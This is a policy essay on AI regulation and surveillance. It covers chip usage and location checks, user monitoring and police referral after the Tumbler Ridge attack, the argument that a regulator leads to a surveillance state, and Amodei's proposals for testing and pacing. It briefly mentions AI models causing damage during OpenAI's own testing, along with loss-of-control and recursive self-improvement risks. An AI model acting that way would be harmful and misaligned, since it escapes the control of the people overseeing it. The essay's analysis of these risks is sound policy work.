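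This protects privacy well, but it shows only whether a chip is busy, not what it is computing, which could be a weather forecast. The method works best for checking an operator's claim that certain chips are idle, or for comparing actual use with a declared schedule. An auditor would need further evidence to find out what a busy chip is doing, and each additional step reveals more about the customer.

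Few companies would have to report if the threshold stayed near the frontier. Belfield expected international rules to concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies, because only they could afford such runs. He acknowledged that better algorithms or training methods that work across scattered data centres would weaken his case. Such advances would also create pressure to lower the threshold. If training a dangerous model took only 10^24 operations, a reporting rule would have to cover runs a hundred times smaller, including many by universities and start-ups.

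### Checking where a chip is

Export officials have a more basic problem because chips sold to one country can end up in another. A location check relies on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, while the server measures the delay. Because the number is random, the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.

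Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server:

greatest distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. But a check designed to catch cheats should use the vacuum speed, because some radio links are faster than fibre. A dishonest owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer.

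Whether 1,500 kilometres is precise enough depends on which places need to be told apart. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out the Chinese mainland and Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away, but it can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. To show that a chip in Taipei is not across the strait in China, a server in Taipei would need a reply in about one millisecond. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where their circles overlap.

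The location check can wrongly flag a legitimate chip or miss a smuggled one. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, and a chip in a secure facility may have no internet connection to reply with. More seriously, someone who extracts the secret key from a smuggled chip could use it to reply from another device near the server. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location only if the key is hard to steal. A missing reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

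The main American bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. As introduced, it would require export-controlled advanced chips to have a location-checking mechanism before a company could ship them abroad. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

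Nvidia opposed compulsory hardware controls. In an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way for outsiders to control a chip would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to worry, because China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Yet Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays.

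That software weakens the claim that location checks are impractical, but it doesn't resolve Reber's objection to a kill switch. Measuring a delay doesn't require the power to turn off a chip, so a law could require the measurement and still forbid a kill switch. The two become harder to separate if a chip must pass regular location checks to keep working, because the server could then disable the chip by withholding approval.

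Reber compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encrypted telephones that kept copies of the keys for the government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups fought it because it would have given officials access to private conversations. A delay check is much less intrusive, since it reveals roughly where a device is but not what it computes. The comparison is most useful as a warning that once every chip contains a secret key, it matters a great deal who controls the keys.

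Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, mostly to companies that run large data centres. The privacy problem arises with chips that individuals own. Export rules define chips by performance, not by who owns them, and in 2023 they covered the RTX 4090, an Nvidia card sold for gaming computers. A location requirement that used the same categories could apply to chips in people's homes.

The least revealing version of the location check would cover only data-centre chips and ask each for a reply about once a month. The server could record whether the chip passed and discard the measured delay. Officials would then have a list of chips that had failed to show they were in a permitted region, but not the location of every chip. If a chip failed the check, they could ask its owner for evidence before sending an inspector.

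### Monitoring users and calling the police

AI companies already monitor their users for misuse. Software typically scores conversations for signs of, say, weapons development or planned violence. Staff may review those that score highly, and the company can warn the user, close the account or contact the police. OpenAI described such a process in August 2025. It said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that the company might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

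Demands for compulsory reporting stem mainly from an attack on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations about violence in 2025 and that employees had debated whether to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police until after the attack, because it had concluded that the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning.

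Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and threatened to act if the company did not change its practices. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police and told the government it would have reported the account under the new ones. The case shows that a company can have relevant information and fail to pass it on. It is unclear whether a report would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what the police could lawfully have done eight months earlier.

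It is also hard to judge a rule from one case that is now known to have ended in murder. In October 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. If one in a million were planning an attack, and software detected 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else, it would find 792 of the 800 attackers and flag about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each attacker. These rates are invented, but even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something very rare. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations.

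A law could require companies to search for threats, to report threats they happen to find, or only to have a policy. American federal law already takes the second approach to child sexual abuse material. Online providers must report apparent material to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police, but they don't have to search for it. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, federal law allows providers to disclose users' communications but generally doesn't require it.

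The European Union goes further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Legislators wrote it for stored posts and files, and it is less clear how it applies to a private conversation with a chatbot. Because companies must report what they know but have no general duty to monitor users, some may be discouraged from looking.

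State AI laws contain a narrower duty of the same kind. California's SB 53 requires the same 24-hour emergency warning as New York's RAISE Act. The requirement covers only incidents that meet the law's definition, such as a loss of control over a model, so a threatening message from a user does not automatically trigger it.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, shows how a government can oversee user safety without receiving names. Operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for social relationships with users, must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and directing them to crisis services. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without identifying users. A regulator could likewise ask frontier developers to report how many conversations their software flagged, how many their staff read, how many they passed to the police,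 and how many of those police reports turned out to be mistakes.

Companies can also study misuse across groups of conversations. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise conversations, remove private details and sort them into clusters. Analysts see a cluster only if it contains enough different users. A regulator could use the clusters to see whether requests for help with hacking are becoming more common, but not to identify one person in time to stop an attack. Totals and clusters can therefore replace broad access by a regulator, but not an emergency call.

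If legislators want compulsory referral, the least intrusive duty would apply only to a specific, credible and imminent threat to someone's life that the company has already found. A trained person would review the case, and the company would send the police the relevant messages instead of the whole account history. It would tell the user afterwards unless doing so would endanger someone. This duty would probably have missed the Tumbler Ridge account, given what OpenAI concluded in June 2025. A looser standard might have caught it, but under any design, loosening the standard would also mean reporting many more people to the police who have committed no crime and are not going to.

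### Which laws contain these measures

Most of this monitoring comes from laws and proposals other than the bills that would create an AI regulator. The FRONTIER Act places its main duties on developers. Gottheimer sponsors the American AI Security Act but put voluntary cloud reporting in a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act. The Chip Security Act and the November rule on remote computing are export-control measures aimed mainly at China. The duties to report users come from criminal law, online-safety law and rules for chatbots, except for the narrow emergency disclosures in the California and New York frontier laws.

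The boundary is not fixed, however. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. SB 53 kept duties for developers but dropped those for cluster operators.

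## The argument that a regulator leads to a surveillance state

A critic can accept that most monitoring of computing and users comes from other laws and still oppose a regulator for AI developers. The objection concerns where the regulator's task would lead as the technology gets cheaper. In its strongest form, it has five premises:

1. The computing needed to produce a given dangerous ability falls every year.
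2. A body whose job is to prevent the danger must follow it to smaller and smaller actors.
3. Following it that far means watching computers, and the people who use them, in general.
4. Governments tend to expand such powers and rarely give them back.
5. There is therefore no point at which the process will reliably stop.

No single author defends all five premises. Some of the writers people quote in support of the argument were arguing against world government, which would be much larger than a national agency.

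### What the critics wrote

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would attack regardless of the penalty. Bostrom concludes that a state could survive such an invention only by watching everyone closely enough to stop attackers while they were still preparing. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which people wear cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags.

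Bostrom describes this system without endorsing it. He writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against surveillance, and he suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, writes in a study for the R Street Institute (2023) that Bostrom thinks mass surveillance is worth the sacrifice. Thierer cites a news article for this claim, but Bostrom's paper doesn't support it.

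Thierer's study is mainly about global control of AI. He argues that no world body could persuade every government to let it watch all research, and that trying could lead to repressive control of communication and movement. But he has made a similar point about national licensing. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reports his view that stopping developers from training frontier models without permission would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. He has also warned against exchanging a hypothetical danger from AI for the real danger of authoritarian control over computing and science.

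The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, draws directly on Bostrom. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he says that stopping everyone from programming dangerous AI would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He was talking about a world state. Fortune (2026) interprets his more recent arguments as an attack on the regulatory state generally, including on demands for outside audits of OpenAI. Extending the argument from a world state to audits is a big step, because an auditor can read a company's safety tests without seeing the public's keystrokes.

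In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, responds to a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for frontier developers. He argues that enforcing it would require "global surveillance of all computers" and the bombing of data centres. But his main fear is that a few companies would have full access to the most powerful models while everyone else used a restricted version.

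The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor provide the most careful version of this argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they oppose "nonproliferation", policies that try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the limits. But they support incident reporting, transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, which make up much of what the lighter American bills contain.

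### How fast the cost falls

Estimates of how quickly training methods improve vary widely. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a figure of about 400% a year, which would mean getting five times as much from the same computing. Researchers at Epoch AI compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Their central estimate is close to a threefold gain each year.

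At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take far fewer in five years:

10^26 ÷ 3^5 = 10^26 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^23 operations

The earlier example of 30,000 chips running for three months would shrink to about 125 chips. The bill would fall from around $130 million to just over $500,000, or to about $145,000 if each dollar also bought 30% more computing every year. A different rate changes the result a great deal:

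| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Chips running for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of Epoch AI's range) | 5 × 10^24 | About 1,500 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | About 125 |
| 5 times (Ball's figure, taken literally) | 3 × 10^22 | About 10 |

These figures are a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI measured how well models predict text, and the cost of training a model that can design a weapon might not fall at the same pace. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only when developers train at large scale. If so, small developers have benefited less than the average suggests.

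But training costs don't matter to someone who can download a finished model. Many developers publish their models' weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The largest open models need several expensive chips to run, but people can rent those by the hour.

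The first premise therefore holds, even though nobody knows the exact rate. Published weights make it stronger than the training figures alone would suggest.

### Whether a regulator has to follow

Whether a regulator must pursue a danger as it spreads depends on its legal duty. If it had to keep a dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, it would have to look for that ability in ever smaller companies and eventually in people's homes. An agency required only to supervise the first few companies that reach the ability would check that they tested the model, protected it from theft and warned people who might need to prepare, and would then move on to the next model.

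Ball thinks absolute control over AI development is unachievable, but he defends frontier oversight because it gives the state a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time.

A delay is valuable only if defenders can use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan call the early-access programme, Project Glasswing, important but insufficient on its own, and warn that many schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. Two months is very little time to help them all. A short delay would help even less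 against a biological threat that required a new vaccine.

Legislators can also raise the threshold as the frontier advances, so that the law still covers only a few developers. New York's revenue test already has a similar effect, because it exempts smaller companies from the duties for large developers, however much computing they use. But if the threshold rises, officials stop supervising new models with abilities that alarmed them a few years earlier. This is sensible if defences have improved by then, but if they haven't, an attack using a small developer's model would lead to strong demands to regulate small developers too.

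Aviation, the supporters' favourite comparison, shows how a regulator can respond to such demands. For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mainly dealt with manufacturers, airlines and trained pilots. Then drones became cheap, and in December 2015 the agency required hobbyists to register any that weighed more than 250 grams. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it later that year. Most registered drones must now broadcast their location during flight, along with the location of the operator or take-off point.

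The FAA did extend its rules to ordinary people when they began flying drones, and it now requires many of them to reveal their location. But it still doesn't require hobbyists to register drones of 250 grams or less. The case shows that a regulator may well expand its reach when a dangerous technology gets cheap, but not that it must keep expanding until it covers everyone.

### From data centres to home computers

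The number of people a regulator would need to watch depends on how far the cost of training has fallen. With cooling and other equipment, 125 chips would draw about 175 kilowatts, which is too much for a house. A rule for customers of that size would cover many universities and start-ups, but hardly any private individuals. Ten chips would draw about 14 kilowatts, roughly what a powerful home car charger can supply. Howard describes a plan by the engineer George Hotz for a training machine with that kind of power supply.

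Getting from 30,000 chips to ten requires a 3,000-fold improvement. With today's chips, this would take about five years at Ball's rate, a little over seven at a threefold annual gain and more than 13 at the slow end of Epoch AI's range. The third premise is correct for a regulator that tries to prevent all such training, because that regulator would eventually have to know what people were doing in their garages.

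Howard thinks home training could matter sooner because gamers could connect their computers and train a large model together. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect showed that part of this was possible when it trained a model on machines spread over three continents. The run used professional AI chips and about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the frontier threshold. Exchanging results quickly enough would be much harder with gaming computers on ordinary home connections.

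To support his claim about surveillance, Howard quotes the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who wrote that enforcing rules on all hardware would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". Shavit considered this unacceptable and instead proposed focusing on large training runs that use specialised chips in data centres. Someone can therefore support enforcement that stops well short of covering all hardware.

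Some supporters want a regulator with a much wider reach from the start. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the advocacy group ControlAI, would require a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations. Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 operations a second would need a separate licence and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so about 100 chips would reach this threshold. Running at 40% of peak speed, a centre of that size would take almost eight years to train a model large enough to need the training licence.

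ControlAI's proposal would also license companies that build applications on a licensed model, and they would have to declare what they planned to use it for. It would ban certain abilities even in models below the compute thresholds, including the ability to improve other AI systems. To enforce that ban, the regulator would need some way to find out about models too small to need a licence. Much of the broad coverage would be there from the start, so critics of a proposal like this don't need to predict that the regulator's powers would grow over time. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, places its main duties on a few large developers.

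Thierer argues that mass surveillance would be unworkable as well as dangerous, because it could never cover every place where someone might do risky research. If so, governments have less reason to attempt it, which weakens the critics' case that a regulator would lead to it. But governments sometimes adopt intrusive measures that don't work, so this offers only limited reassurance.

Howard proposes regulating how people use AI instead of how it is developed, because he thinks a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 weakens that argument, because the models did their damage during the company's own testing. Regulating use could also lead officials to monitor ordinary people, since a law against harmful uses by individuals would be difficult to enforce without learning what they do. Howard mainly wants to regulate organisations that use AI in medicine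 or connect it to sensitive infrastructure, where this is a smaller problem.

### How bank reporting grew

American bank reporting is a good test of the claim that monitoring powers grow, because the system is old and its size is well documented. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to obtain records useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. Treasury rules from 1972 required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000.

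That threshold was still $10,000 in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $73,000 in 2023 and would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports. Because the threshold stayed the same while prices rose, the requirement came to cover smaller transactions in real terms without a vote in Congress.

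Officials and legislators also expanded the system deliberately. Since 1996 banks have used a standard report for activity they consider suspicious, and they may not tell the customer about it. They filed about 62,000 of these reports in 1996. The government later required money transmitters, casinos, brokers and insurers to file them too. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Treasury received 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports.

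After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act added intelligence work against international terrorism to the purposes of the bank-reporting law. Using a power or data beyond its original purpose like this is called function creep. In March 2025, the Treasury temporarily lowered the cash-reporting threshold to $200 for money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border.

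Investigators find the reports useful. In a GAO survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, published in 2020, an estimated 72% of staff had used them to investigate crimes between 2015 and 2018. But law enforcement seems not to use the great majority of individual reports. GAO found in 2024 that law enforcement had accessed only about 5% of the cash reports filed over the previous decade, though that figure may not include some use by agencies with their own copies of the data. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks and found that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports in 2017 led to follow-up from law enforcement. Banks have little reason to be selective, because the government can fine them for failing to file a report but rarely punishes them for filing an unnecessary one.

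The growth of bank reporting is strong evidence that a surveillance system can expand far beyond its original size. It is weaker evidence that supervising companies turns into surveillance, because bank reporting collected information about customers from the start. The history of bank examiners is a closer comparison. Federal examiners have supervised national banks since 1863, and for more than a century no general law required those banks to report their customers' cash transactions to the government. Once Congress passed such a law, examiners began checking that banks complied. An agency that inspects companies can therefore end up enforcing surveillance of their customers, though in this case that required a new law.

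Compute thresholds could also become outdated, like the unchanged $10,000 limit. Ball points out that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will later cover smaller firms, because computing gets cheaper. Better training methods also let developers build a dangerous model below the threshold. An outdated threshold could therefore burden more harmless companies while missing more of the dangerous models, which would give officials a reason to lower it.

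### Powers that governments gave back

Governments sometimes give up such powers. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself built-in access, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive decisions later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan also write that terrorist attacks with dynamite contributed to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

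There have been later reversals too. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a register of company owners that Congress had ordered four years earlier.

In all three cases, the people affected knew about the measure and had the means to fight it. Programmers and software companies fought the encryption rules, the public learned about the telephone records from a leak, and business owners had to fill in the ownership forms themselves. By contrast, bank customers usually never learn that their bank has filed a suspicious activity report on them. These few cases suggest that secrecy helps a power last. AI developers would know about every duty a regulator placed on them and have plenty of lawyers to challenge it. Their users would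 be much less able to fight a rule that made developers report on them secretly.

The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Monitoring powers often grow, sometimes without anyone deciding that they should, but governments also withdraw them when the people affected can see them and object.

### What a crisis would do

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in sudden jumps during the world wars and the Great Depression. After each crisis it shrank, but not to its previous size. Critics of an AI regulator can cite this "ratchet" to support their claim that government powers rarely return to their earlier level.

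Thiel gives a more dramatic version of this argument in the Hoover Institution interview. He suggests that a future tyrant would gain power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering "peace and safety", and that people would be so afraid of the alternative that they would accept a surveillance state they would normally reject.

Supporters can use the same history to argue for acting early. If the largest expansions follow disasters, a modest regulator that prevents a disaster could leave the state smaller than it would otherwise become. Bostrom argues that even a surveillance project could lower the risk of totalitarianism if well-intentioned people started it in calm times and it prevented a worse project during a crisis. American legislators move fast when frightened. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, and the AI kill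 switch bill appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure.

The events of 2001 also show the limits of preparation. Congress had created a special court in 1978 to approve national-security wiretaps, but the Bush administration bypassed it. The bank-reporting system also already existed, and Congress expanded it. Bostrom accepts that a system built in advance creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could use it for purposes its designers never intended.

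Whether it is wise to prepare early therefore depends on what information the new institution would hold. An agency that supervised a handful of developers could give a frightened government a narrow option, such as suspending one model, and would have no large collection of citizens' records to misuse. A national database of cloud customers would be much more useful to a government that wanted to watch people. The crisis argument is a fairly good reason to create a supervisor for developers in advance, but a poor reason to build the database.

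### Where oversight could stop

Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of strong intervention to say "where they would draw the line". They ask whether supporters would restrict models with published weights, require approval for every release or control the movement of researchers between countries. They argue that anyone who can't answer should expect the demands to keep growing as AI improves.

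The argument that a regulator leads to a surveillance state is fair, but a supporter of a small regulator can answer most of it. The agency would supervise companies above a high threshold, collect no records about their users and have no authority over computers in people's homes. It could suspend a dangerous model without having to approve every safe one. A later Congress could change these limits, but it would have to do so openly.

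Published weights are the hardest case. If an American developer plans to publish a dangerous model, the regulator can block publication or allow it. Blocking it seriously restricts the developer and everyone who would have used the model, but it doesn't require watching the public. Allowing it means accepting that people will use the model without supervision. The regulator can adopt either policy and go no further. Surveillance becomes tempting when a government allows a model to spread and then tries to control the copies.

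A foreign model could bring this about even if American policy were consistent. Moonshot doesn't need the US government's permission to publish a model, and anyone in the United States with enough storage can download it. If officials decided that such a model was too dangerous for private use, they would have to monitor downloads, cloud accounts or personal computers to enforce a ban. This is probably the most realistic route from AI safety to surveillance of ordinary people, and it could happen without an AI regulator, because export-control and national-security officials might demand the same measures.

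The fifth premise is therefore too strong. There are workable places to stop, although a government may not stay there after a disaster. The overall argument is also less certain than its individual premises. As an illustration, if someone gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, all five together would have a chance of about 33%. A one-in-three chance of a surveillance state would be an excellent reason not to create a regulator, but the risk would depend on the kind of regulator. It would be highest for an agency legally required to stop anyone from obtaining a dangerous model, and much lower for one that supervised a few large companies and had no duty to pursue every copy.

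## What proportionality requires, and the danger it is weighed against

Even a regulator that never watches the public restricts what companies may do, so a government needs a good reason to create one. European courts judge such restrictions by a test of proportionality, which has four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure must serve a purpose that a government may lawfully pursue, such as protecting life.
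2. **Suitability.** It must help to achieve that purpose, though it need not achieve it completely.
3. **Necessity.** There must be no less restrictive measure that would work equally well.
4. **Fair balance.** The burden must not outweigh the benefit, even if the measure passes the other three steps.

A ban on training any model above a certain size would easily pass the first two steps, because it aims to protect life and an untrained model can't hurt anyone. It would fail the third if safety tests protected people just as well, and it might fail the fourth if it also deprived the public of many useful medicines.

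The third step rejects a rule only if a milder one would work at least as well. Suppose one rule prevents 90% of a certain harm and costs companies $100 million, while a milder rule prevents 88% and costs $10 million. The stricter rule still counts as necessary because the milder one is slightly less effective. At the fourth step, a court would have to decide whether the extra two percentage points were worth $90 million.

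### Where the test comes from

The test grew out of German limits on the police. In 1882 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled that the Berlin police could not restrict the height of buildings to protect the view of a monument, because their general powers covered only the prevention of danger. West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed the idea in 1958, when it reviewed a Bavarian law limiting the number of pharmacies. Bavaria had refused to let a pharmacist open a new one because it thought too much competition would lead to careless practice. The court accepted that public health was a legitimate aim. But it did not believe that free entry would endanger it, and it thought Bavaria could regulate how pharmacists worked instead of how many pharmacies there were. Most of the American AI bills likewise supervise developers without deciding who may become one.

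The European Court of Justice adopted proportionality around 1970, and the EU treaties now require every EU institution to follow it. Britain's Supreme Court set out the four-step version in 2013, in a case about financial restrictions on an Iranian bank.

Since 1981, American presidents of both parties have ordered most executive agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, in money where possible, and to show that the benefits justify the costs. The analyst adds up all the effects, including lives saved, which the Transportation Department values at about $13 million each. A small benefit to millions of people can therefore outweigh a severe burden on a few. A proportionality test, by contrast, requires an equally serious justification for a severe restriction on a basic right such as privacy. A measure also fails the test if a milder one would have worked as well, however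 large the net benefit.

Proportionality limits how far a government may go once precaution has justified acting. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Alone, this principle could justify almost any restriction on AI, since nobody can prove a model harmless before it is trained. The European Commission's 2000 guidance limits this principle by requiring precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to revision as the evidence improves.

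### Applying the test to a single safety evaluation

The four steps are hard to apply to AI because there is no agreed way to measure what a safety test reveals or how much it burdens a developer. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to apply them to one kind of requirement, that a developer run a particular test on its model. The paper grew out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work. It treats the legitimate aim as part of suitability, which leaves three steps.

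Whether a test is suitable depends on how much it reveals about a specific risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and human behaviour.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect a meaningful change in ability, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- **Specific:** it measures an ability that matters to the risk, such as a step in a cyberattack.
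- **Rigorous:** it follows the standards of measurement science, so that its results are valid and reliable.

At the necessity step, the regulator compares tests. A test is necessary if no other test reveals at least as much for a lower burden. The burden includes staff time, computing and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or an interruption to the service. The regulator then weighs what the test reveals against its burden, taking account of how risky the model appears and how large the developer is. It can give less weight to burdens that a developer has brought on itself, such as a delay caused by leaving testing until the week before a launch.

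In practice, this means starting with a cheap test and moving to a more expensive one only if the result is worrying or unclear. The paper illustrates this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval points the model towards the code that contains a planted flaw. If the model fails with that help, it is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is only weak evidence of risk. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most.

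Tests like these quickly become obsolete. Four months after the paper appeared, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning the best models had come close to the highest achievable score. CyberGym could no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, so it no longer met the sensitivity criterion. A law that named it would have kept imposing the same burden while yielding less and less information. Legislators would do better to name the risk and let the regulator choose the tests and replace them.

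### Amodei's case for a regulator

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made one of the fullest public cases for a regulator that could block a model. His June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) begins with two reasons not to regulate early. One is the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs well. The other is the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks from AI would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as SB 53, partly to produce evidence for more precise rules later.

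Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, most importantly in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He thinks models, like aircraft, should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

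Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the company's own proposal, whose rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The risks covered are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research.

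The comparison with aviation explains why people accept official approval for a dangerous product, but it is a poor guide to how well approval would work for AI. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, but as Hadfield points out, no established science predicts what a frontier model will do. Medicines are an even more awkward comparison, because in the same essay Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he urges reform before AI overloads the system. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in about four months, so a model could be superseded before even a one-year review was finished.

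Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
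- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test frontier models. The government could block their release, training or internal use, but only through a defined administrative process.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would have roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
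- **Pacing.** The law would also moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. If each model speeds up work on its successor, new generations could arrive faster than people can test them. Amodei has suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Even a 90-day wait would allow about four new generations a year, so the rule would mainly limit the fastest scenarios and let much of today's development continue at its current pace.

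Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these ideas. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the essay came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei also wants the government to restrict China's access to chips and data centres and to crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both measures would hold back competitors that sell similar services more cheaply. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

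That criticism fits the measures against distillation better than it does the rest of the plan. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt most start-ups, while embedded evaluators and a government veto would bind Anthropic itself. But a company that helps write the rules can still steer them towards tests it already passes. The political scientist Steven Cohen told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies", which is a good reason to build expertise inside government, whatever Amodei's motives are.

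Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. Anthropic's recent caution unintentionally supports him, because it shows that a company acting alone can give up a lot and gain the public very little time. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

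### What the tests of hacking ability found

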